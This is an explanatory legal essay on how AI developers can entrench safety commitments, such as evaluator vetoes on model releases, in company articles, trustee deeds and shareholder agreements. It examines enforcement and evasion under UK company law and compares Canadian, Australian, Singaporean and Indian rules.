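But a majority can also entrench the opposite policy. The investors could propose an article that allows the board to release any model and can be altered only with their consent. If the founders missed the meeting, the investors could pass it alone. The founders could later challenge the article under *Allen*, but they would have to show that the investors had not acted in good faith for the company's benefit.

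A company that can get every member to agree to the entrenchment should do so, even though the law does not currently require it. The entrenchment would then meet the condition in subsection (2) if ministers ever brought that subsection into force, and no member could easily complain that the others had forced it through.

### The example company's numbers

If the safety clause is an ordinary article, the founders and investors can repeal it with their combined 85%. The table compares this with three stricter rules, assuming that everyone votes and the safety trustee objects:

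| Rule for changing the clause | Founders and investors (85%) | Founders, investors and staff trust (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Special resolution | Can change it | Can change it |
| 90% of votes cast | Cannot | Can change it |
| Special resolution and staff trust's consent | Cannot | Can change it |
| Special resolution and safety trustee's consent | Cannot | Cannot |

A higher majority is the weakest of the three, because it depends on who holds the shares at the time of the vote. Suppose the company doubles the number of its shares in a funding round and the staff trust buys none. The trust's stake falls from 14% to 7%, and it can no longer block a 90% majority. Even with 14%, the trust can't block a change if it fails to vote, because the founders and investors have 85 of the remaining 86 votes. A consent condition has neither problem, because it names the person who must agree, and failing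 to respond doesn't count as agreement.

Another method is to give the safety trustee extra votes on any resolution to change the clause. *Entrenching Provisions in the Articles*, published in the *Business Law Review*, considers how weighted votes might work alongside entrenchment to protect minority shareholders. If the company has 100 shares with one vote each, the trustee's single share would need 34 votes to block a change. The other members would then have 99 of 133 votes, or 74.4%, just short of the 75% needed for a special resolution. With 33 votes, the trustee could not block the change, because the others would have exactly 75%. New shares would also change this calculation, unless the article fixed the trustee's votes as a proportion of the total.

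### Protecting the condition itself

Suppose article 30 contains the safety clause, and article 31 forbids any change to article 30 without the safety trustee's written consent. If article 31 does not also protect itself, the founders and investors could try to repeal it by special resolution, and then repeal article 30 by another special resolution at the same meeting. A judge might refuse to allow such an obvious evasion, but to avoid the risk, article 31 should also require the trustee's written consent for its own amendment or repeal.

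The consent condition should also protect the definitions. If article 2 defines "release" and is unprotected, the members could redefine the word to exclude access through the company's own website, without amending article 30. They could also add a new article that overrides the existing text. The condition should therefore cover any change to the articles that would weaken the safety clause.

The rules for replacing the trustee need the same protection, because otherwise a majority could appoint a trustee who will consent. The company also needs a successor in case the trustee is dissolved. Without one, nobody could give consent, and the company might be left with an outdated test that it could change only under section 22(3).

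### Why the guardian needs a share

Now suppose the safety trustee transfers its 1% to the staff trust and keeps only its right to consent. The members are then the founders, the investors and the staff trust. If they all agree to repeal the safety clause, section 22(3)(a) allows them to do it without the trustee's consent. They may not need a meeting, because English courts have long accepted the informal agreement of every member in place of a resolution.

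That agreement is quite plausible when the company is waiting for an evaluator's report on a profitable model. All three groups own shares that would become more valuable if the company released the model. The staff trust's trustees would have to consider its beneficiaries' interests, which might favour the release, and the only person appointed to put safety first would have no say.

While the trustee keeps its 1%, the other members can't use this route without its consent, because section 22(3)(a) requires the agreement of "all the members" and they hold only 99% of the votes. A single share would be enough for the trustee to block the change. Mark Loy, whose holding in Spring Media fell to 0.004% during the *Saxon Woods* litigation, could still have prevented a unanimous agreement.

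The other members could use their 99% to add an article that forces the trustee to sell its share. In *Brown v British Abrasive Wheel* (1919), shareholders with 98% of a company tried to add an article that would let them buy out the remaining 2%. The judge stopped them because the change was not for the benefit of the company as a whole. Later judges have allowed compulsory purchase where the company had a good reason, such as a member who ran a competing business. The consent condition should therefore expressly cover any article that could take away the trustee's share.

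A takeover is more dangerous because it requires no change to the articles. Under section 979, a bidder who offers to buy all the shares and acquires at least 90% of those covered by the offer can generally compel the remaining holders to sell. If the founders, investors and staff trust accept, the bidder will have 99%. The trustee can ask a court to stop the compulsory purchase but may not succeed.

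The company can reduce this risk by putting the trustee's share in a class of its own. The 90% test applies to each class separately, so a bidder cannot meet it for that class unless the trustee sells the share.

### A company with one shareholder

If one person owns all the shares, that person is "all the members" for the purposes of section 22(3)(a). A parent company can therefore remove an entrenched safety clause from its wholly owned subsidiary's articles at any time, even if the articles require an outside guardian's consent to change the clause, its definitions or the consent requirement itself. The subsidiary's directors have to follow the clause only while it remains in the articles. This is a serious limitation of entrenchment for any developer owned by a larger technology company, as DeepMind is by Alphabet.

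The simplest solution is for the parent to give the guardian one share in the subsidiary, in its own class and with the protections against a forced sale. The parent keeps nearly all the profits and votes, but it is no longer the only member. If the parent refuses to give up a share, it could instead sign a deed promising the guardian not to change the clause. *Russell v Northern Bank* supports such a promise, because a shareholder may agree how to use its votes. But if the parent changes the clause before the guardian can get an injunction, the guardian may have only a claim for damages, and it will struggle to prove that it lost any money.

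Charity law can restrict a company's members even when they are unanimous. Section 21 preserves the special rules on how charitable companies may alter their constitutions, and in England and Wales a charitable company needs the Charity Commission's consent to change its objects. The consent requirement protects the charity's purposes, but it would be of little use to a developer that needs to sell shares to investors.

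### What the legislators disagreed about

Parliament debated entrenchment more than the duty of independent judgment in section 173. TheyWorkForYou's *Public Bill Committees* (2006) lists 65 speeches on clause 22, which became section 22, in the Commons committee on 20 June 2006. It lists seven on the clause that became section 173.

The government's published case for entrenchment was mostly about continuity. The Bill was reducing the memorandum to a short historical record, so section 22 let companies protect rules in the articles instead. Minority shareholders gain most from this, since they can invest on particular terms without fearing that a 75% majority will later remove those terms. Someone who funds an AI developer because of its safety clause has the same interest in keeping that clause.

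The Conservative spokesman on the Bill, Jonathan Djanogly, said that the clause originally allowed members to entrench articles for the life of the company. At the Bill's second reading in the Commons, he argued that this was "contrary to the concept of shareholder democracy". He gave the example of directors with enough shares to entrench their right to a large salary. The government then amended the clause in committee so that members could change an entrenched article if they all agreed. Djanogly welcomed this but said it did not go far enough, and his party proposed removing entrenchment from the Bill.

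The amendment did not really solve the problem in Djanogly's example. A director who has entrenched his own salary and owns a single share can refuse to agree to a change, just as the safety trustee can. Djanogly's objection is stronger against the current law than against the text Parliament passed, because subsection (2) has not been brought into force. Directors with 75% of the votes can therefore entrench an article after other people have invested, without their agreement.

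The argument is weaker against a safety clause that every member has accepted, since nobody has lost a vote without agreeing to it. Later shareholders can read the articles before they buy, but they may still be bound by a test that everyone except the trustee considers useless. The members could limit that risk by making the entrenchment expire after, say, seven years unless they renew it. Without renewal, however, the founders and investors could repeal the clause by special resolution in the eighth year, even if the test still worked.

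## Who could enforce a safety commitment, and how could it be escaped?

Usually only the company, its members and people who have a contract with it can enforce a safety commitment. Someone injured by an unsafe model cannot normally sue to enforce the company's articles, even if the members wrote them to protect the public. Timing also matters, because a court can stop a release much more easily than it can undo one. A company can escape a commitment by persuading the other party to waive it, by paying damages, or by moving the model to a company that never made the commitment.

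### The other party to the contract

The ordinary remedy for breach of contract is damages, which put the claimant in the financial position it would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. This works badly for a safety promise. Suppose the example company promises a hospital that it will sell no untested model to anyone, and then sells one to a bank. The hospital has lost no money, so a court would probably award it only a token sum. A study guide from Oxford University Press describes the "black hole" that can result when a contract is meant to benefit a third party. Traditionally, the third party could not sue, and the party who could sue had no loss to recover. The safety trustee would likewise have no loss to recover under its deed.

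The contract can deal with this by fixing in advance the sum the company must pay, say £20m for each untested release. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the Supreme Court held that such a clause is enforceable unless the sum is out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in performance. In an appeal decided with it, a car park operator recovered £85 from a driver who had overstayed, although it had lost no money as a result. A trustee that exists to prevent unsafe releases clearly has a legitimate interest, but a hospital would find it harder to show one in what the company sells to banks.

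An injunction, a court order not to do something, is more useful than money. English judges readily grant one to enforce a clear promise *not* to do something, so the contract should forbid the company from releasing an untested model, as well as requiring it to test its models.

A trial may be a year or more away, however, and the trustee would need a temporary injunction within days. To get one, the trustee must usually promise to compensate the company if the court later decides it should not have granted the order. If the release is worth £10m in sales, a trustee with one small office cannot credibly promise that, and the judge may refuse the injunction. The company could help by agreeing in the deed not to ask for such a promise, or by paying for insurance to back it.

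If the trustee doesn't act in time to stop a release, what a court can do depends on how the company released the model. If customers use the model through the company's servers, a court can order the company to switch it off. But if the company has published the weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone may have a copy, and no court order will recover them all.

Specific performance is a court order to carry out a promise to do something. Courts are wary of making orders they would have to supervise constantly, and in *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997) the House of Lords refused to order a supermarket to stay open for the rest of its lease. A judge might order the example company to give a named evaluator access to a particular model, but probably not to run a good testing programme for five years.

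### A member who relies on the articles

Section 33 of the Act (*Effect of company's constitution*, 2007) binds the company and its members to the constitution as if each had covenanted to observe it. A member can therefore sue the company for breaking some of its articles, but courts have generally allowed this only for rights held *as a member*. In *Eley v Positive Life* (1876), the articles said that Eley would be the company's solicitor. When the company stopped using him, he could not enforce them, even though he had become a shareholder. If the example company's articles give "the evaluator" a veto, and the evaluator also owns a share, the company could similarly argue that the evaluator does not hold the veto as a member. The articles should therefore attach the veto to the safety trustee's share.

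*Quin & Axtens v Salmon* (1909) is more encouraging. The articles gave each of two managing directors a veto over certain property deals. Salmon used his, and the shareholders tried to override him by ordinary resolution. He sued as a shareholder, and the House of Lords upheld an injunction stopping the company from going ahead. Lawyers still disagree about how to reconcile this with *Eley*, but the case is good authority that a bare majority cannot override a veto in the articles.

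A member's position becomes much weaker once the company has signed a contract with a customer, because sections 39 and 40 of the *Companies Act 2006* normally make the contract binding even if the articles forbade it. Under section 40, the same applies to limits in members' resolutions and shareholders' agreements, and the law presumes that the customer acted in good faith unless someone proves otherwise. The law protects the customer because members can choose and watch their directors, whereas a customer would otherwise need a lawyer to read the articles before every purchase.

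Section 40(4) preserves a member's right to stop an act beyond the directors' powers, but not an act that fulfils a legal obligation the company has already taken on. Suppose the directors sign a contract on 1 March to deliver an untested model on 1 June. The trustee could seek an injunction in February, but by April it would be too late to rely on the directors' lack of power. The trustee could still sue on its own deed, which is a separate promise.

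The articles should therefore require the board to notify the trustee before it signs a contract to sell any model above the threshold. It would also help if the company's standard terms made delivery conditional on the evaluator's report, because the company would then have no obligation to deliver an untested model.

The directors remain liable to the company for exceeding their powers, even when the customer's contract stands. But section 41 generally allows the company to cancel the contract if the customer is a director of the company or its parent, or is connected with such a director.

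### Derivative claims and unfair prejudice petitions

The company normally decides whether to sue its directors, and Quinn Emanuel's *Derivative claims demystified* explains that a court will not substitute its own view if the majority chooses not to litigate. A derivative claim is an exception, but in England and Wales or Northern Ireland, section 260 of the Companies Act 2006 allows only a member to bring one, and any damages go to the company. The claim can be for carelessness even if the director made no personal gain, according to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*.

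The member needs the court's permission to continue a derivative claim. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the court will refuse permission if there is no prima facie case, or if a person following the duty to promote the company's success would not pursue the claim. That is a serious obstacle if an untested release has made the company £10m and nobody has yet been hurt, because the company has no loss to recover. The trustee would do better to act before the release, since a claim can concern a proposed breach as well as a past one.

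*First of its kind "derivative action" climate case falls* explains that ClientEarth had to buy shares in Shell to meet the rule on membership and sue Shell's directors. It also had to present its case as a wrong done to Shell itself. A campaigner could not easily buy shares in the example company, because they are not on a stock exchange and the directors can refuse to register a buyer.

An unfair prejudice petition gives the court more choice of remedy. The remedy in *Saxon Woods* was a buy-out, but section 996 lets the court make any order it thinks fit. The court can tell the company to stop doing something, regulate its future affairs, or forbid it to alter its articles without the court's permission. The trustee should ask for one of these orders, since it does not want to be paid to leave. It should also ask for a temporary injunction, because a final decision can take years. In *Saxon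 Woods*, Spring Media missed its deadline at the end of 2019, and the Supreme Court did not give judgment until July 2026.

### People harmed by the model

Outsiders cannot use the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* to enforce a company's articles. Section 1 allows a person who is not a party to a contract to enforce a term if the contract expressly says so. It also allows this if the term purports to benefit that person, unless the parties did not intend them to enforce it. But section 6(2) excludes any contract that binds a company and its members under section 33 of the *Companies Act 2006*. An article saying that "any person harmed by an untested model may enforce this clause" would therefore give that person no right to sue on it. The government's note on section 33 calls the constitution "a special kind of contract" and confirms that it gives rights only to the company and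 its members.

A sensible reason to keep outsiders' rights out of the articles is that members need to be able to amend the articles, and an outsider who had relied on one might otherwise be able to object. But this means people who could be badly hurt by a model have to hope that a member will act for them.

A separate contract can fill the gap. Section 1 lets the parties identify outsiders by name or as a class, and the members of the class need not exist when the parties sign. The safety trustee's deed could allow every hospital that uses the company's models to enforce it, and a hospital that suffers loss from an untested model could claim real damages. The directors could hardly justify promising damages to the whole population, but they might let a wide class of people seek only an injunction.

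A shareholders' agreement could also give outsiders rights, because it does not normally bind anyone under section 33. If the parties make it part of the constitution, they may no longer be able to use it to give outsiders rights.

An injured person may still be able to sue in negligence, which does not depend on the articles. The company's failure to follow its own safety clause could then be evidence that it was careless. The claim might get the person compensation, but it is unlikely to have prevented the release.

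### Can a court tell a member how to vote?

A court will not generally order the members of an ordinary company to vote as the court thinks best, but it can hold them to a voting agreement. In *Puddephatt v Leith* (1916), the judge ordered a shareholder to vote as he had promised. Without such an agreement, the example company's investors can vote to repeal the safety clause for a quicker profit, as long as they do not use a majority to oppress the other members.

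Members of a charitable company may be in a different position. The UK Supreme Court's *Lehtimäki and others v Cooper* (2020) concerned the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a charity with more than $4bn in assets, founded by Sir Christopher Hohn and Jamie Cooper. After their marriage broke down, they agreed that Cooper would resign as a member and trustee, and that the charity would give $360m to a new charity she had founded. This counted as a payment for a director's loss of office, so the members had to approve it. Two of the three members, Hohn and Cooper, had a conflict of interest, and the third, Dr Marko Lehtimäki, had not decided whether to approve the payment.

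The charity's trustees, who were also its directors, asked the court to decide for them whether to make the grant. The High Court judge found that the grant was in the charity's best interests, although he accepted that a reasonable person could disagree. He then ordered Lehtimäki to vote for the grant. The Court of Appeal reversed that order because Lehtimäki had not breached any duty, but the Supreme Court restored it.

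The Supreme Court held that Lehtimäki was a fiduciary when he voted on the grant, and so had to consider only the charity's purposes. The judges disagreed about why they could direct his vote. Lord Briggs, joined by Lord Wilson and Lord Kitchin, said that the court had settled what was best for the charity, so a fiduciary who vetoed it would breach his duty. Lady Arden thought that this reasoning took away his right to reach his own honest view. She preferred to treat the case as a rare exception to the principle that courts do not interfere with a fiduciary's proper use of discretion.

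The decision would help enforce only some safety commitments. If the safety trustee is itself a charitable company limited by guarantee, and its members have to approve a payment to a departing director, a court might direct their votes in circumstances like those in Lehtimäki. That would not mean the court could direct the venture investors' votes, because Lady Arden confirmed that shareholders in an ordinary company can generally vote as they please.

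The case also raised the question of fetters, because the charity's counsel objected that it would be unclear whether members could make voting agreements if they were fiduciaries. Lady Arden answered in general terms that a charity's constitution can tailor its members' duties, and gave the use of proxies as an example. A charity that wants its members to promise their votes in advance should therefore say so in its articles.

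### Replacing the directors, or forgiving them

Removing the directors does not cancel a commitment in the company's contracts or articles, but it removes the people who were willing to keep it.

Section 168 of the *Companies Act 2006* gives the director some protection. The members must give special notice, normally 28 days, and vote at a meeting. The director can speak there and usually have a written statement of reasonable length sent to every member beforehand. This gives a safety-minded director a proper way to tell all the members about an untested model, without the private lobbying that got Andrew Tinkler into trouble. The director also keeps any right to compensation for losing the job.

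The articles can go further and defeat section 168 by protecting a director who is also a shareholder, as Company Law Club's *Director's removal from office* warns. The leading case is *Bushell v Faith* (1970), about a family company in which a brother and two sisters each held 100 shares. The articles gave a director three votes per share on any resolution to remove him. The sisters cast 200 votes to remove their brother, he cast 300 against, and the House of Lords held that the resolution had failed. Parliament had required an ordinary resolution but had not specified how companies must allocate votes.

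The example company could use the same method to protect a director whom the safety trustee nominates. With 100 shares in issue, the trustee's single share would need to carry 99 votes on a resolution to remove that director, because the other members would also have 99 and a tied resolution fails. But this protects only one seat, and the majority can appoint more directors to outvote the trustee's nominee. The trustee should therefore also have a veto over releases, and the company should entrench both clauses.

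The members can also forgive directors after a breach, which is called ratification. Section 239 requires only an ordinary resolution, but excludes the votes of the directors concerned and of members connected with them. If the founders are the directors who released an untested model, their 40% is not counted. The investors then hold 45 of the remaining 60 votes and can ratify the breach alone. If they do, the court must refuse permission for a derivative claim.

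However, ratification does not cancel the trustee's rights under its deed or amend the articles. It is also doubtful whether an ordinary resolution can excuse every breach of an article that takes a 75% vote to change. Even if shareholders can excuse a release that has already happened, *Salmon* suggests that they cannot authorise the next one by ordinary resolution.

### Waiver and payment

The other party can usually release the company from a contract. But if the contract gives outsiders rights, section 2 of the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* can stop the parties from removing those rights without the outsiders' consent, for example once the company knows that the outsiders have relied on its promise. The contract can exclude this protection, so a hospital relying on the safety trustee's deed should check whether the deed does so.

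The company can also break its promise and pay damages. If it expects a release to bring in £10m in sales and cost £2m in damages, it has a financial reason to do so. Agreeing in the contract on a sum of £20m removes that reason, at least until the company builds a model worth £100m. A sum that rises with the revenue from the release would deter the company for longer, provided that it stays in proportion to what the other party is trying to protect.

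### Moving the model to another company

A contract binds the company that signed it, not other companies in the same group. The example company could sell a model to a sister company, transfer the engineers who built it, and let the sister company release it. The safety clause in the first company's articles would not bind the sister company either.

The courts will sometimes stop this. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), a man who had agreed to sell his house transferred it to a company he controlled to avoid the sale. The judge ordered him and the company to complete it. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), Lord Sumption explained such cases by saying that a court may disregard a company's separate personality when somebody uses it to evade an existing obligation. If the example company transferred a finished model the week before its evaluation was due, a judge might well grant an injunction against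 both companies. The case for an injunction would be much weaker if the sister company had trained its own model, perhaps with some of the same staff, before anyone thought about evading the promise.

Dealing with this in the contract is safer. The company can promise not to transfer a model above the threshold, or the means to reproduce it, unless the recipient signs the same commitment. Its parent should sign too and promise to keep the whole group within the rules. The articles should restrict transfers as well as releases. If the buyer belongs to one of the founders, section 41 may also allow the company to cancel a transfer that the articles forbid.

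### Insolvency

Insolvency can defeat a safety promise without anyone intending to evade it. Once a company goes into administration, claimants generally need the administrator's consent or the court's permission to start or continue legal proceedings against it. The administrator must act in the creditors' interests and may sell the company's models to pay them. The buyer is not a party to the company's contracts or subject to its articles. If the company goes into liquidation, the liquidator can disclaim an unprofitable contract, leaving the other party to claim money as an unsecured creditor.

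Directors may have to consider creditors' interests before a company enters liquidation or administration. Under *BTI v Sequana* (2022), this duty arises when the company is insolvent or close to it, or when insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. Creditors' interests then carry more weight as the company's position worsens, and prevail once one of those procedures is inevitable. In that case, a company had paid its parent a dividend of €135m in 2009 and became insolvent almost ten years later. The Supreme Court held that the directors did not have to consider creditors' interests when they paid the dividend, because insolvency was not then imminent or even probable.

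Suppose the example company has two months' cash left and an untested model that a customer will buy for £30m. If the restriction is only in a contract, the directors may decide that breaking it is best for the creditors. If it is in the articles, section 171 still requires them to obey it. They could ask the members to change the clause, but the trustee may refuse. The company may then fail without selling the model, and an administrator could sell it a month later.

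One possible answer is for the safety trustee to own something any buyer would need. For example, it could hold the copyright in essential software and license it only for use with tested models. The investors would probably resist this, because it would reduce the value of the company's main asset when they were trying to recover their money.

### A promise that a public body polices

A public enforcer does not have to prove it has lost money. British takeover rules already provide such an enforcer for promises companies make during a bid. In 2014 the American drug company Pfizer tried to buy AstraZeneca and spoke of its long-term commitment to the UK. According to Fortune (2016), Pfizer claimed this promise was legally binding, but its chief executive then admitted to members of parliament that there would be job cuts. The bid failed, and the Takeover Panel, which regulates bids for British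 public companies, tightened its rules.

The Takeover Panel's *Post-Offer Undertakings and Intention Statements* (2014) distinguishes statements of what a company *intends* to do after a bid from undertakings about what it *will* do. A statement of intention must be honest and have reasonable grounds. An undertaking binds the company for a stated period, unless a condition written into it applies. The company must consult the Panel before giving an undertaking and then report on its compliance. The Panel can require an independent supervisor, and can ask a court to enforce the rules under section 955 of the *Companies Act 2006*. The Panel noted that its powers work best before a breach, because it may be difficult to undo what a company has already done.

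SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, gave such undertakings in 2016 when it bought the Cambridge chip designer Arm for £24bn. It undertook to at least double Arm's UK staff and increase its staff elsewhere within five years, and to keep the headquarters in Cambridge for that period (Oxford Law Blogs, 2016). According to City AM's *SoftBank confirms creation of 1,700 UK jobs as part of £24bn*, Arm started with 1,749 UK employees, and the accountancy firm Grant Thornton acted as supervisor.

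SoftBank kept its promise. UKTN's *Arm cuts 40% of UK jobs created by SoftBank's 2016 pledge* (2022) reports that Arm had more than 3,500 UK staff in 2021 but cut about 700 of those jobs the next year. The undertaking had expired by then, according to The Daily Telegraph's *Arm cuts 40pc of jobs pledged in deal*. Arm attributed its lower headcount to a restructuring and the separation of one of its businesses. ITPro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out* reports that some of the staff who counted towards the target came from SoftBank itself, but the rules allowed this. Arm might have grown quickly without any undertaking, so the case is better evidence that a company will comply with a precise, supervised promise than that such a promise will change what the company does.

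An AI developer could use the same system only in a takeover that the Panel regulates, and the Panel would not normally regulate a sale of the example company. But if a technology group bid for a listed British developer, it could undertake that for five years the developer would release no model above a stated threshold without an evaluator's report. The evaluator might also serve as the supervisor. The Panel would not enforce a similar promise made directly to a government department, because it leaves such promises for their recipients to enforce.

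## Do other Commonwealth countries allow stronger commitments?

Some do, at least in theory. A South African company can forbid any amendment to a chosen clause of its constitution. An Australian company can make an amendment depend on an outsider's consent, and the members apparently need that consent even if they all agree. Canadian shareholders can take a decision away from the board and commit themselves to making it in a particular way. Singapore and India have entrenchment rules much closer to Britain's.

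The difference matters most to a developer with a single owner, because a British parent company can remove an entrenched safety clause from its subsidiary's articles without anyone else's agreement.

### Canada: taking the decision away from the board

Canadian judges used to apply the rule against fetters to shareholders who were also directors. In *Motherwell v Schoof* (1949), an Alberta court refused to enforce an agreement among shareholders because it controlled what they would do as directors. The Supreme Court of Canada was more lenient in *Ringuet v Bergeron* (1960). Three shareholders of a Quebec company had promised to vote together and keep one another in office, and anyone who broke the promise had to give up his shares. Two of them forced out the third, who sued for their shares and won. The court treated the promise as one about their votes as shareholders, which they could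 cast as they liked.

After these cases, shareholders could safely agree on who would sit on the board, but not on what the board would decide. Canada's federal Parliament changed this in 1975 by creating the unanimous shareholder agreement. According to the Government of Canada's *Unanimous Shareholder Agreements* (1996), this kind of agreement becomes part of the company's internal constitution, alongside its articles and by-laws. This avoids the doubt in English law about whether a contract signed by every member has constitutional force.

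Section 146 of the *Canada Business Corporations Act* (1985) now contains the rules. Shareholders can restrict the directors' powers to manage the business, in whole or in part, through a written agreement that all the shareholders join. People who hold no shares may also join. Anyone who later buys shares subject to the agreement automatically becomes a party. A buyer who had no notice of the agreement can cancel the purchase within 30 days of finding out about it.

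Suppose the example company's investors sold their 45% to a fund that refused to sign anything. A shareholders' agreement would not bind the fund if the company were British, but if it were Canadian, the fund would have to accept the agreement or cancel its purchase. Section 146 mentions purchasers and transferees but not people to whom the company issues new shares, so the company should still ask each new investor to sign.

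If the agreement gives one of the directors' powers to a party, that party also takes on a director's duties and liabilities for it, and the directors are relieved of theirs to the same extent. These can include liability for unpaid wages under section 119. A Government of Canada research paper quotes an older version of the provision on these agreements, which transferred the powers and duties only to shareholders. The current wording covers any party who receives the power, including an outsider.

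The example company's shareholders could therefore let the safety trustee decide whether to release any model above the threshold. But the trustee would owe a director's duty to act in the company's best interests, even though its job was to protect the public. It would also risk personal liability, and a small charity might not accept that risk.

A simpler agreement would forbid the release of such a model until the evaluator had reported, and give no one the power to release it sooner. The trustee would not have to take over any of the board's work. The trustee could refuse to change the agreement, and nothing in section 146 suggests that refusing would make it responsible for running the company.

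Subsection (6) preserves shareholders' freedom to fetter their discretion when they exercise directors' powers under the agreement. Without it, a shareholder who takes over a director's duties might also take over the rule against promising in advance how to use the power. Shareholders could, for example, promise one another in 2026 to reject every untested model until 2033. Because the subsection mentions only shareholders, a trustee that takes over the release decision should hold at least one share if it wants to make the same promise.

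A sole owner could also sign an agreement with an outside trustee. Under ordinary contract law, the owner would need the trustee's consent to change it, unless the agreement provided otherwise. Section 146 does not specify how to end an agreement. Ontario's company statute expressly allows the parties to choose their own amendment procedure, and investors would probably insist on one that does not give every small shareholder a veto.

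Canadian law also lets more people enforce the commitment. Under section 247 of the federal Act, a court can order the company or its directors to comply with a unanimous shareholder agreement. A shareholder can apply for the order, and so can anyone else the court considers a proper person. The court might accept a safety institute named in the agreement. Customers have much the same protection as in Britain, because the company cannot ordinarily use a breach of the agreement to escape a contract with an outsider who did not know of the breach.

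The main difficulty is getting every shareholder to agree at the start. Four groups of shareholders might manage it, but a developer with hundreds of employees who own shares directly could fail if one of them refuses. Employees who hold their shares through a trust are easier to include.

### Cohere's promises to the Canadian government

Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI for businesses and governments, recently made promises to Canada's federal government, an investor with an interest in public safety. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) said on 29 October that the government would invest up to C$1.6bn. In return, Cohere will keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters, create at least 1,000 technical jobs and spend at least C$1.7bn on computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030. It will also keep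 working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

Most of these promises are easy to check, but the one about safety is not. Cohere could work closely with the institute and still release a model that the institute thought dangerous. A promise to give the institute every model above a stated threshold 60 days before release would be much more useful.

The government will pay in stages and receive regular progress reports, so until the last payment it may be able to withhold money if Cohere breaks its promises. McIntyre (2026) reported in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* that the state corporation that negotiated the deal had declined to disclose the terms. Opposition politicians wanted to know how much of Cohere the government would own, how much influence it would have, and what would happen if Cohere were sold or missed its commitments.

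The funding round valued Cohere at C$35.7bn, so C$1.6bn would buy the government roughly 4% of the company if it paid the same price as other investors. A holding that small could not block a special resolution by itself. The government would need a veto in the articles or a contract, or a unanimous shareholder agreement.

A unanimous agreement would also need the consent of Cohere's other shareholders. Schwarz Group, a major investor in the German AI developer Aleph Alpha, led the round, which also included Nvidia, Bell Ventures and Inovia Capital. Cohere announced a merger agreement with Aleph Alpha in September 2026, with headquarters planned in both Toronto and Berlin. If Cohere is a federal corporation, it can use section 146. If it is an Ontario corporation, the equivalent is section 108 of the province's Business Corporations Act, according to The Founders' Lawyer's *Unanimous Shareholder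 Agreement*.

The German federal government is investing much less, taking a symbolic one-euro stake in Cohere that comes with special rights, according to *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, a report by the news agency dpa. The safety trustee's share in the example company is also valuable because of the rights attached to it.

### Australia: consent that the members cannot waive

Section 136 of Australia's *Corporations Act 2001* lets a company amend its constitution by special resolution. ASIC's *Adopt or change a company constitution* explains that this requires a 75% majority, the same threshold as in Britain. Under subsection (3), the constitution can provide that the resolution has no effect unless the company also meets a "further requirement". The wording is wide enough to cover a higher majority, a delay or the consent of an outside guardian.

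This differs from British entrenchment in two ways. First, under subsection (4), the company must meet the further requirement before changing or repealing that requirement, unless the constitution provides otherwise. A British drafter has to write that protection in.

The more important difference is that section 136 has no exception for unanimous members. Suppose the example company were Australian and the safety trustee had a right of consent but no share. The founders, investors and staff trust could all vote for repeal, but the resolution would have no effect without the trustee's consent. A parent that owned every share would face the same obstacle. A judge might allow unanimous members to waive a requirement that existed only for their benefit, but that argument is much weaker when the requirement protects the public.

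The trustee should still hold a share. The constitution operates as a contract among the company, its members, its directors and its secretary, so a trustee outside that group could struggle to enforce its right in court. A court can also change the constitution when members complain of oppressive conduct, so even this form of entrenchment is not absolute.

As in Britain at present, a company can add such a requirement late, by special resolution.

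### When new articles break an old contract

A company might instead promise a customer by contract that it will keep its safety clause. *Carrier Australasia v Hunt* (1939), a decision of the High Court of Australia, shows that the company could still remove the clause but would owe damages. Hunt had a fixed-term contract as managing director. The company altered its articles to give itself a power to remove directors, then used it to remove him. The alteration was effective, but the company had to pay Hunt damages for breaking his contract.

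The House of Lords reached a similar result the following year in *Southern Foundries v Shirlaw*, which also concerned a managing director. The court reasoned that a company keeps the power to change its articles, but that doing so does not release it from a contract.

Hunt had lost a salary, so a court could work out his damages. A hospital whose supplier repealed a promised safety clause would usually have no such loss, so it would again need an agreed sum or an injunction against the release.

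In Australia, the company can avoid much of this problem by making the hospital's consent a further requirement under section 136(3), so that repeal without it would have no effect. But few companies would want to ask a customer's permission to change their constitution, and an independent trustee is a more natural choice.

### Singapore: every member must agree

Singapore's rule resembles what the British rule would be if section 22(2) were in force. Under section 26A of the *Companies Act 1967*, a company can include an entrenching provision when it is formed, but can add one later only if all its members agree. All the members must also agree before the company can remove or alter the provision.

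Another excerpt of the Act on LawPlayer defines an entrenching provision as one that requires a majority above 75% or some other condition before the company can change a stated clause, or that rules out the usual method of amendment. The safety trustee would need only one share to stop the other shareholders from removing the provision, whether or not the drafter had protected it.

The trustee can veto changes to the entrenching provision, but not necessarily changes to the safety clause. If the provision lets a 90% majority of shareholders change the clause, they can do so without amending the provision. The company should therefore make the trustee's consent a condition of changing the clause.

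In Singapore, as in Britain, a sole owner can remove an entrenching provision without anyone else's consent. Singapore is also a poor choice for a developer that adopts its safety policy after raising money, because any investor can block its entrenchment.

Singapore amended other parts of its company law on 6 May 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Companies Act Revised on 6 May 2026 to Protect Shareholders* (2026) lists changes to the approval needed to vary the rights of a class of shares, and to the calculation that determines whether a bidder can buy out the remaining shareholders. A company that gives its safety trustee a separate class of share should check both changes.

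### India: put the promise in the articles

Section 5 of India's Companies Act 2013 allows entrenchment in words very close to those of the British section. A company can entrench a clause when it is formed. After that, a private company needs every member to agree, but a public company needs only a special resolution, so 75% of the votes can bind everyone else.

Section 5 has no equivalent of the British exception for cases where all the members agree. So if the articles require an outside trustee's consent, the members seem to need it even when they are unanimous, as in Australia. But India's Parliament did not say so expressly, and an Indian court might rely on the British rule against unalterable articles to read the section more narrowly.

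Directors in India have less protection than British directors when they follow a contract. Section 166(3) requires a director to exercise independent judgment, but it lacks the British exceptions for company agreements and for conduct that the company's constitution authorises. An Indian court could fill the gap by following *Thorby v Goldberg* and holding that the directors exercised their judgment when they signed the contract. That would be sensible, because Indian companies need long-term contracts as much as British ones do, but the Indian statute leaves more room for argument.

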